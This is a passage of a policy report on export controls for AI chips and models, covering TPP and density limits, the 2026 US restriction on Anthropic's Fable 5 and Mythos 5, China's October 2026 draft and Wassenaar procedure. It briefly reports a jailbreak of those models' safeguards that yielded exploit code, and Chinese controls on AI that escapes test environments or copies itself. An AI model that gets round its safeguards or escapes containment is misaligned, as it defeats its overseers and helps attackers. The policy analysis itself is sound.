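Exporters need a licence to sell upper-tier data-centre chips to China. For lower-tier chips, the 2023 rule allowed them to notify the government instead and wait 25 days for a possible objection.

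The density limit makes it harder to avoid the controls by replacing one controlled chip with several smaller ones. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres. If a designer divided it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would have a third of the silicon, so the density would still be about 6.0 and all three would remain in the upper tier. Dividing the A100 into four would avoid the controls, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, below the rule's lowest threshold. The buyer would then need to package and connect four times as many chips, which adds cost and slows the system down.

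The lower tier makes other ways to avoid the limit expensive. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 falls outside the tier only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Chipmakers can print at most about 858 square millimetres in a single exposure, so a chip with one die can avoid the tier only if its TPP is below 2,400. A chip just under that figure still needs about 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. The manufacturer therefore has to use nearly the largest possible die and sell the chip with only a small part of the performance that much silicon could provide.

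### Three chips against the limits

Nvidia's specifications for three chips show how the American and European limits work. The data sheet for the main version of the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations. TPP is calculated from the rate without sparsity, which is half as high.

| | A100 | H100 | H20 |
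|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | 312 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP (the row above × 16) | 4,992 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Die area, in square millimetres | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | about 6.0 | about 19.4 | about 2.9 |
| United States, 2023 limits | Upper tier | Upper tier | Below both tiers |
| European Union, 2025 limit | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
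| European Union, from 20 November 2026 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The A100 narrowly falls in the American upper tier on both grounds, exceeding the TPP threshold by 4% and the density threshold by 2%. The H100 is far above both. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the H100 and the later H200 have the same processing performance, so the H200's TPP is also about 15,800. A related IFP analysis puts both chips at almost ten times the control threshold. That ratio fits the rule's lowest TPP value of 1,600, but the chips' TPP is only about 3.3 times the main threshold of 4,800.

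The H20 falls 32 TPP points, just over 1%, below the lower tier. Its density of 2.9 is also below 3.2, the level at which a chip of its speed would be covered. These narrow margins were deliberate. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, described Nvidia's new chips for China as exactly at the limit on both measures. According to Wccftech, the H20 uses the same large die as the H100, with 78 of its 144 core blocks active. The H100 has up to 132 active, so this difference explains only part of the 85% drop in TPP. The H20's active blocks must also do much less AI arithmetic than they could.

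Whether the 2023 limits succeeded depends on their aim. Nvidia complied with them, and Chinese buyers got a chip with less than a sixth of the H100's peak arithmetic performance. Under the 2022 limits, they could buy the A800, which kept all of the A100's peak arithmetic performance. In that sense, the 2023 limits were much harder to design around.

The European Union first set a higher limit, a TPP of 6,000, which applied from November 2025 and left out the A100. National Law Review reports that the 2026 update added data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 if their density is at least 5.92. This density test brought the A100, by then six years old, onto the EU list. The EU adopted both the earlier limit and the update without a Wassenaar consensus.

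The two systems still differ. The EU has no equivalent of the American lower tier, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 5 would need an American licence for China but would not be on the EU list. Exporters therefore have to check both sets of limits. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to submit its chip controls to Wassenaar, where governments could have agreed on a single set.

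### Sparing ordinary chips

Both systems also consider whether a chip is intended for data centres, which no data sheet can settle. The American rule excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the manufacturer neither designs nor markets them for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this exclusion to keep the rule from covering more and more consumer products as they improved. The EU limits its new density band to items designed for data centres.

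This works well for most gaming cards, but two chips with identical circuits could be treated differently if a company markets one for games and the other for servers. The American exclusion therefore stops at 4,800, whatever the intended use. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, was above that figure, and Tom's Hardware lists it among the products that Chinese buyers could no longer get without a licence. Nvidia then released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

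### What peak arithmetic misses

TPP measures how fast a chip could calculate if its data always arrived on time. The data often arrives late, and memory speed then matters more, especially in inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests.

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token for a single user, the chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens per second with this model. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, so its limit is about 57. By this calculation, the H20 is about 19% faster, even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

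The advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once and use them for all requests in a batch. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck again, as it usually is in training. TPP is therefore a better guide to a chip's value for training than for inference. This difference matters more now that developers use more computing power to run models, for example to let them reason at length before answering.

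A limit based on TPP and density alone also cannot distinguish the H200 from the H100. They have the same logic die, but the H200 has six stacks of more advanced memory, compared with the H100's five, and IFP says this gives it better inference performance.

The United States has since taken memory into account. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, would need a licence for China. It left the published TPP thresholds unchanged. Its 2026 licensing policy for H200-class chips also caps memory bandwidth. A regime could add such a cap to its control list, since manufacturers now publish memory bandwidth, but every extra parameter makes classification more complicated and gives governments another number to negotiate.

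A second weakness is that per-chip limits do not restrict how many chips a buyer can connect. About seven H20s together match the peak arithmetic performance of one H100. The H20's links also run as fast as the H100's, at 900 gigabytes per second according to Wccftech, while the 2022 rule's threshold was 600. When the United States dropped the interconnect test, it closed one route around its controls but also made the chips that remained legal easier to combine.

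As early as 1999, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox found that Chinese users were connecting lower-end computers to obtain more computing power, and recommended that computers proposed for export be tested for this. APP partly accounts for such combinations by adding up the performance of the processors in a machine, whereas TPP applies to a single chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls rest on the assumption that restricted buyers cannot combine weaker chips to reach the same computing power, but provide no means of preventing it.

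The cost of a cluster of weaker chips depends on how weak each chip is. IFP estimated that a training cluster built from B30As, a smaller version of Nvidia's B300 that the company had hoped to sell in China, would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. The B30A is far above the American limits, so evading those limits could cost more. The estimate still helps explain why governments measure performance density. A small chip with the same performance density as a large one is almost as good for building a cluster, while a buyer of H20s pays for a lot of silicon that adds little performance.

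### When a limit should move

Wassenaar governments raised their computer limits when ordinary business machines were about to reach them. They also relax controls when buyers can get the same item elsewhere. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the plenary that chose 70 WT also removed fluorinated silicone fluids from the list because countries outside the arrangement had learned to make or obtain them, and raised a power limit for one type of laser from 15 to 25 watts for a similar reason.

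The same reasoning could support a higher limit for AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B has a TPP above 5,000, according to TechPowerUp, which is more than the A100's, so an exporter might argue that the A100 should not need a licence. But the number of chips that outside suppliers can deliver is more informative than the speed of their best one, because buyers may not be able to get enough of a substitute. TechPowerUp cites an estimate that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s in China, while Chinese companies planned to obtain about 550,000 of the Huawei chips. If the Huawei chip had been available in any quantity, there would have been less demand for the H20, which had under half its TPP.

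The American government had traditionally tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, which allowed its limits to rise with the technology. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States now needed as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit widens the lead automatically, because the best chips improve while the best legal export stays the same. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs? (2026)* estimates that the resulting performance gap is a factor of 23.6 and that policy changes then under discussion could reduce it to 3.54.

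The wider gap has drawbacks. A fixed limit encourages local substitutes and gradually extends to products no longer considered advanced. The A100, for example, dates from 2020. There is little reason to control it if a group only wants to restrict the latest generation, but a group that wants to restrict a country's total computing power may still want to, because old chips add to that total.

Governments should sometimes lower a limit. The American revision of 2023 extended controls to chips that officials had thought too slow to matter, and the EU's update of 2026 did the same. Better software can also justify a lower limit, since a developer who needs fewer operations to train a dangerous model can use weaker chips. But consumer products are also improving, so halving a limit may affect a handful of data-centre chips in one year and a large share of gaming cards a few years later. Governments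 then rely more on exclusions based on intended use.

None of these changes is automatic. Ansari notes a similar weakness in the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The computing power used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, and the Act allows officials to update the threshold but contains no formula for doing so. Wassenaar has no formula either. Its members allowed a few years' margin when they set the limit in 2021, and they would have to agree again to change it. Members have usually been able to raise limits, which suits exporters, but Russia could block a lower limit for AI chips.

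## Deciding what counts as exporting an AI model

A chip is an object that a company sells and ships, so governments that want to control it mainly have to agree on a number. With an AI model, they first have to decide which part to control and when it counts as having left the country. The United States has given two answers since January 2025 and withdrawn both. China proposed another in October 2026.

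### Why models fit export lists badly

Sending even a very large model abroad takes little time. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 40 minutes. Moonshot promised to publish the weights within two weeks of the release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, officials have no particular buyer to assess.

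The leading American developers usually keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to the model (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

Deciding which models are dangerous enough to control is also hard. Governments have often measured models by the computing power used to train them, because developers can calculate it before they finish a model. But better data and methods can produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and developers can improve a model after training by giving it tools or more time to reason. They can also train a new model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation, which gives the new model some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

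Size is not a reliable guide either. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American government test of how well Kimi K3, one of the largest open models in the world, could attack computers, the skill that worried officials most in 2026. In one part, which used 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser component, Kimi K3 failed every time to run its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models succeeded in 20 cases on average. In a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. How much harm a model can do therefore depends partly on safeguards that the developer can change, and users sometimes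 get around, without any change to the weights.

### The parts a government could control

Existing control lists could cover parts of a model as software or as technology. Wassenaar governments define technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". SIPRI thinks this could conceivably include algorithms, training data and trained models. The definition's examples include "models", along with blueprints and formulae. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the same word was in the American definition by 1996, so its drafters were unlikely to have had AI in mind.

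Most software and technology entries also cover only items connected to another listed item. Software needs a licence if its maker specially designed or modified it to develop, produce or use that other item. Technology needs one if it is "required" for the other item to reach the controlled level of performance. A model trained to guide a listed missile might well need a licence on this basis. A general chatbot probably would not, even if a missile engineer found it useful.

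The test gives different results for different parts of a model. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as required for any one product, and developers have published most of them anyway. Raw training data is also general, but SIPRI notes that it becomes more specific as people select and label it. A collection of radar images labelled by type of warship, for example, has few civilian uses. Arms manufacturers often select and label their own data, which makes it easier to classify.

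Wassenaar's definition of technology already includes technical assistance, so an engineer who teaches a foreign company to train a missile-guidance model may need a licence even without sending any files. Weights are the most valuable part of a model to control, because a recipient with the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Existing definitions are weakest on access to a running model.

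Catch-all controls cover some unlisted models, for example when the exporter knows that a model will go into a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. But an exporter of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what the customer will do with it. SIPRI warns that controls on every widely useful model and data set would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

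### Open weights and the exemption for published information

Export lists generally exempt information in the public domain because licensing cannot restrict access to what anyone can already obtain. In the United States, free speech is another reason, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links the exemption for published software to the First Amendment. Vagle considers it an open question whether courts will treat model weights as speech, but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections regardless.

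Under the exemption, a developer might need a licence to send controlled weights to one foreign company, but not to publish the same weights for every company in the world. Exempting a model makes sense if people have been downloading it for months, but less sense if it is a new release, because publication is the step that spreads the weights. A government that wanted to control open-weight models would have to act before publication, and would then be deciding what researchers and companies may publish.

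A government that stopped its developers from publishing model weights could hurt them commercially. Chinese developers have won trust and users around the world by publishing their weights, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The restriction might also achieve little if developers elsewhere released comparable models.

### The American control on closed weights

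In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the United States added model weights to its control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The law firm King & Spalding summarises the entry as a worldwide licence requirement for closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. About 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need 100 days to perform that many operations.

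The rule exempted open weights and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, closed models above the threshold that were less capable than the best open one. This was a sensible way to keep the control up to date, because each stronger open model would release some closed models from it. But exporters would have had to compare models' capabilities, and a threshold based on computing power is attractive mainly because it avoids such comparisons.

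The control also extended to models trained abroad. Under the rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), weights came under American jurisdiction if they were produced in a foreign data centre that used controlled chips. So did versions that were later fine-tuned or quantised (stored with less precise numbers to save memory). If a customer from outside a group of favoured countries rented computing power to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

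Companies based in the favoured countries could receive weights without applying for a licence if they kept the weights out of countries under an American arms embargo and stored them in a facility that met set security standards. These requirements resemble the conditions of supply in older regimes. The control did not cover people who only used a model online.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the entry on weights among the deletions, and Holland & Knight say the provision on foreign-trained weights was also removed.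 Because the government never enforced the rule, there is no evidence of whether companies could have applied its tests or whether it would have kept weights from anyone.

### The letters about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration took a very different approach in 2026. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the AI developer Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip companies about certain Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic's letter applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the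 United States without permanent residence and some of the company's employees.

Anthropic could not separate American from foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The government was worried about cyberattacks. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that would let users ask for previously unknown software flaws and working code to exploit them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon was one of the companies that had warned officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model,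 not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the letter.

Anthropic replied that the flaws in its safeguards were minor and that other companies' models had them too. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and it thought this process did not meet that standard. Administration officials complained that the company had not responded seriously to the warnings, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

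Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the department had not published its tests or criteria. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for both on 18 June. Their letter, Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether officials had tested them all against one standard. The later test of Kimi K3 gives the government's case some support. If the best closed models were far better at writing exploits than a leading open one, an attacker could not have downloaded an equivalent. But the test did not compare the safeguards of different closed models, which was the point of Anthropic's objection.

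On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He did not mention Fable 5, the weaker model, so for a few days nobody outside the company could use it, even though selected organisations could use Mythos 5. The department withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, also describes them as lifted, although S&P Global still called the reversal partial in mid-July.

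### Whether a model's answer is an export

American regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The June letter therefore depended on the idea that Anthropic released its models whenever it let a foreigner use them.

There are good reasons to doubt this. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat the remote use of software as an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access,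 and this suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

The government's best argument is probably distillation. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of copying its models' abilities by asking them huge numbers of questions. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access may have much the same result as handing over technology. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation also depends on volume. A Canadian lawyer who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract gets nothing that would help build a rival model. The argument therefore supports limits on bulk querying much better than a ban on all foreign users.

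Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another basis for control, which is that some individual answers might count as technology. Instructions for making a controlled missile part would need a licence if an engineer emailed them abroad, and arguably also if a chatbot produced them for a foreign user. This avoids the question of whether anything has been released, since the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers could help to make.

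The letter's scope was also a problem. One of the regulations Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for such a broad requirement.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in court on 23 June. The department withdrew its restrictions a week later, which left the legal question unresolved. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that in November the bureau also asserted control over some remote use of chips, despite its earlier guidance that providing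 computing capacity was not an export.

### China's draft

China's proposal of 16 October 2026 covers 40 technologies, 23 in AI and 17 in other fields. The commerce and science ministries would prohibit exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* says the entry for frontier models covers weights, source code, designs and related technology. A model would need a licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, or placed in the top ten of a domestic or international ranking. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives a narrower account, in which the controls apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger security or the economy. Colville describes a separate entry for such data. The difference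 matters to companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which already have models above two trillion parameters.

The ranking test measures capability more directly than computing power does, and the ministries would never have to update it. But a model could move in or out of the top ten because a competitor released something new, and several organisations publish different rankings. An exporter negotiating a contract over several months could not be sure whether the model would need a licence by the end of the negotiation.

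Other entries depend on what a system can do. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI that generates malicious code and of systems that are highly successful at escaping from isolated test environments or copying themselves. They would require licences for AI that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. A commerce ministry spokesperson said such technology could be used against critical infrastructure and that the government wanted to keep AI under human control.

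The ministry also addressed the question raised in the American letter. In etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), the spokesperson says the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would therefore be an export, though a company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Offering the model to foreigners through an API, a website, an app or a subscription service would not be an export. Putting a lightweight version on a customer's own device would not be an export either, but this is harder to reconcile with the test because some form of the weights does leave the country.

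Technology that is already public would be exempt, but a company that wanted to publish a new restricted model would need an automatic licence. The ministry said officials would approve such applications almost as soon as they received them. Colville asks whether this would just be extra paperwork or a new way to control China's open-source developers. The government would at least learn about releases through the applications, and it could later make approval less automatic.

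According to ChinaTalk, the interim registration duty is triggered by assigning ownership of the technology abroad, licensing it abroad, or a change that puts its owner or controller in foreign hands. The ministry can add other events. ChinaTalk thinks the government is using the registrations to gather information before it decides what to license. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that exports already under way on 16 October must also be registered. The comment period ended on 15 November.

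| | United States, January 2025 | United States, June 2026 | China, October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above 10²⁶ training operations, if stronger than the best open model | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Models above a size, computing or ranking threshold, and some specific capabilities |
| Sending weights abroad | Licence | Licence | Licence, sometimes automatic |
| Use over the internet | Not covered | Licence | Not covered |
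| Publishing new weights | Exempt | Not addressed | Automatic licence |
| Outcome | Never enforced, removed November 2026 | Withdrawn 30 June 2026 | Draft, with registration in force |

### The intrusion-software control of 2013

Wassenaar governments have already had to rewrite one software control because it covered too much. They added the control, on "intrusion software", in December 2013 to restrict companies such as Hacking Team and Gamma Group, whose spyware had reached governments that monitored journalists and dissidents.

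The definition of intrusion software covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path of execution so that it follows instructions from outside. The governments controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

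Security researchers objected that this wording described a technique rather than a harmful purpose. Most attacks work by altering a program's path of execution, but researchers do the same thing to prove that a flaw is real. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to send that company a working demonstration and an explanation. A multinational company might have needed licences for its own engineers to discuss an attack. The exemption for published information made things worse, because a researcher could legally publish a flaw for everyone, including criminals, more easily than report it privately.

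The EU adopted the entry at the end of 2014. When the United States proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. The US government dropped its proposal and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

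The governments agreed on the main changes in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability to those who can fix it, or to respond to a cyber incident. They replaced the vague references to operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower term "command and control". They also exempted software that only provides updates the device's owner or operator has authorised. The definition of intrusion software stayed essentially the same. The United States brought the revised entry into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

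A control on AI models that find software flaws could repeat the mistake, because defenders use the same ability to repair their systems. The June letter cut off both attackers and defenders. The department took two weeks to restore Mythos 5 to organisations that protect American infrastructure, and foreign defenders waited longer.

### What a common definition would have to settle

The American control of 2025 and the Chinese draft both treat sending weights abroad as an export, do not restrict online use, exempt weights that are already public and include a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Governments that wanted a common definition could reasonably start with the transfer of unpublished weights, which also fits existing law better than online use does.

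They would still disagree about new open-weight releases. An exemption like the American one lets developers decide whether to publish, while a licence requirement gives officials a say beforehand, even if they almost always approve. A group could limit the requirement to models that fail a specified safety test, but its members would then need to agree on the test.

Governments would need to decide separately whether online access to a model counts as an export. If they leave it out, they have to rely on developers to check their customers and maintain safeguards against misuse. Governments that include it should specify which kinds of access count. Counting bulk querying that could support distillation, or access with the safeguards removed, would be much easier to justify than counting every question from abroad.

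The definition also needs a measure that exporters can apply. Training computation is simple, but it misses distilled models and covers some large models that are not especially dangerous. Capability tests are closer to what governments care about, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can test a model together. Governments would have to specify the tasks, the tools the model may use and whether its safeguards are on. They would also need a rule for modified versions, since a developer can fine-tune a model after the test.

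Another decision is whether giving a foreign national access to a model counts as exporting it. Under a rule based on nationality, a Dutch engineer in California might need a licence to work on a model that her American colleagues can use freely. Members of a supplier group would probably want to exempt one another's citizens and companies, as the 2025 rule did for companies from favoured countries. They would have to decide separately whether to exempt companies that are based in member countries but have owners elsewhere.

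SIPRI suggests that governments instead start by naming the uses that should trigger a control, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and adding list entries for specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition. They could also publish guidance on when a model counts as "required" technology or "specially designed" software. This would leave general models mostly uncontrolled, but officials and exporters already know how to work with this kind of list entry.

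## Reaching agreement, and acting when one member blocks it

A new list entry, whether for a chip, a lithography machine or model weights, starts as one government's draft. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, all 42 participating states must accept the draft before it becomes a common control. A routine change can be adopted in a year. A new technology can take up to three, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several important proposals have not been adopted, and the governments behind them have found ways to impose the same controls without a Wassenaar decision.

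### A year of amendments

Wassenaar governments negotiate in private, but two leaked American diplomatic cables describe how the Experts Group worked in the late 2000s. Governments submitted proposals around February. Their experts then met in Vienna for about two weeks in spring and another two in September, before the December plenary.

According to WikiLeaks' *cable 09UNVIEVIENNA214* (2009), experts at the spring 2009 meeting reviewed 53 national proposals, four counter-proposals and 11 "non-papers" (informal, non-binding notes). They agreed on 15 proposals and parts of three others, a record for a spring meeting. Ten of the 15 came from the United States.

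Most proposals therefore needed at least one more round. WikiLeaks' *cable 08UNVIEVIENNA559* (2008) reports that the United States had ten proposals left over from the spring of 2008 and won agreement on eight that September. Japan had made a counter-proposal to one of the other two. The experts asked the plenary for a mandate to continue work the following year on three harder subjects (encryption, low-light sensors and satellite-navigation receivers). When they discussed a revised text on satellite navigation in spring 2009, only Russia reserved its position. A subject that misses one December plenary normally has to wait for the next, which helps explain how a new technology can take three years.

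The experts work on wording and numbers. Under Wassenaar's published criteria, they consider whether countries outside the arrangement can supply the item, whether governments could control its export effectively, and whether it can be specified clearly and objectively. A separate General Working Group handles policy. The plenary then makes the formal decision, and publication follows quickly. In 2025 the plenary met on 3 and 4 December, and the new lists came out on 5 December, according to a newsletter from the University of Liège (2025).

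National adoption takes much longer, even in a country that supported the change. The December 2021 plenary agreed to control four technologies that the United States considered especially urgent, including two semiconductor materials, gallium oxide and diamond, and software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the most advanced processors. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls established on four emerging and foundational technologies* describes the American rule implementing these controls, published in August 2022. Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) records that the December 2022 decisions entered American law about ten months later, on 18 October 2023.

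### What consensus buys and what it costs

The main benefit of this procedure is wide adoption. Every participating government has accepted the wording, so companies in 42 countries work from much the same definitions. CSIS notes that Singapore and Israel, like Taiwan, have adopted similar controls without participating. The repeated rounds of review also give engineers and officials from countries that make a product a chance to object if an entry covers too much. They don't always notice when one does, as with the 2013 control on intrusion software, which went through the same process.

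Consensus also makes it harder for one power to turn the common list against a rival. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement is not formally directed against any state. This neutrality probably reassures participants such as India, South Africa and Türkiye, but it also means that Wassenaar could not openly adopt a control against China, even if Russia left.

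The drawback of consensus is that any participant can block a change, and the number of participants has grown. Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, counts 33 founding states, so nine more governments can block a change now than at the founding. Experts also need consensus to correct an entry that turns out badly.

The rule applies to more than lists. Brockmann and Héau report in *The multilateral export control regimes* that neither the missile regime nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group could agree on a public statement after its plenary in 2022 or 2023. Russia would accept so few countries as chair that Brazil ended up leading both groups at once. Wassenaar has had less trouble choosing a chair. Italy, Japan and South Korea have since held the position in turn, although all three have restricted exports to Russia.

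### The proposals that failed after 2022

Wassenaar could still agree on leading-edge chip technology in December 2021, less than three months before Russia invaded Ukraine. After the invasion, the United States proposed controls on certain quantum technologies, and Russia reportedly blocked them. For this, Brockmann and Héau cite public remarks by Alan Estevez, who then headed the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Netherlands said in 2023 that it would propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, based on its new national rule. The Dutch trade minister warned at the time that Russia might block the proposal and that consensus was unlikely. Wassenaar has not adopted the proposal.

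Less is known about the talks on AI chips. The United States planned to submit its 2023 limits to Wassenaar, and the EU later adopted a chip limit as one of several controls that Wassenaar had discussed but not agreed on. Neither fact shows which governments objected or how far the talks got.

Evidence of Russia's role has become stronger. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) said only that Russia was "reported" to have blocked controls on emerging technologies, and cited the Senate testimony of Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official. In September 2025 the Commission made the claim itself. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of list changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. Because 26 EU countries take part in Wassenaar, the Commission could easily have asked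 people who were at the meetings.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has still added some controls since 2022. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) reports new controls on equipment for making certain electronic components, and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports others on suborbital spacecraft and the technology for producing metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* therefore overstates when it says that Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions since 2022. Russia seems to block additions selectively. Delays also occur because some technologies change so quickly that a draft is partly out of date before governments can agree on it.

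The December 2025 plenary achieved less. The chair's statement mentions no new controls, only updates, clarifications and removals. Governments removed certain temperature sensors from the list and revised the entries for imaging sensors, seabed-surveying equipment and ceramic composites. They also revised the limits for lasers that carmakers, shipbuilders and aerospace companies use. In the EU list, according to National Law Review, the general power limit for single-mode lasers in one common range of wavelengths rose from one kilowatt to two. A new entry also covers some lasers above 1.5 kilowatts with a fairly narrow spectrum, so the revision did not only loosen controls. None of the changes the chair listed concerned AI chips or chipmaking equipment.

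South Korea was due to chair the Wassenaar Arrangement's next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, on the arrangement's 30th anniversary. The arrangement had not published a result by 5 December.

### Why the other members cannot expel Russia

Officials and researchers use the phrase "Wassenaar minus one" for cooperation among the participants other than Russia. American and EU officials discussed the idea at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. CSIS distinguishes three versions: expelling Russia, founding a new regime, or keeping Wassenaar while like-minded governments match one another's national controls.

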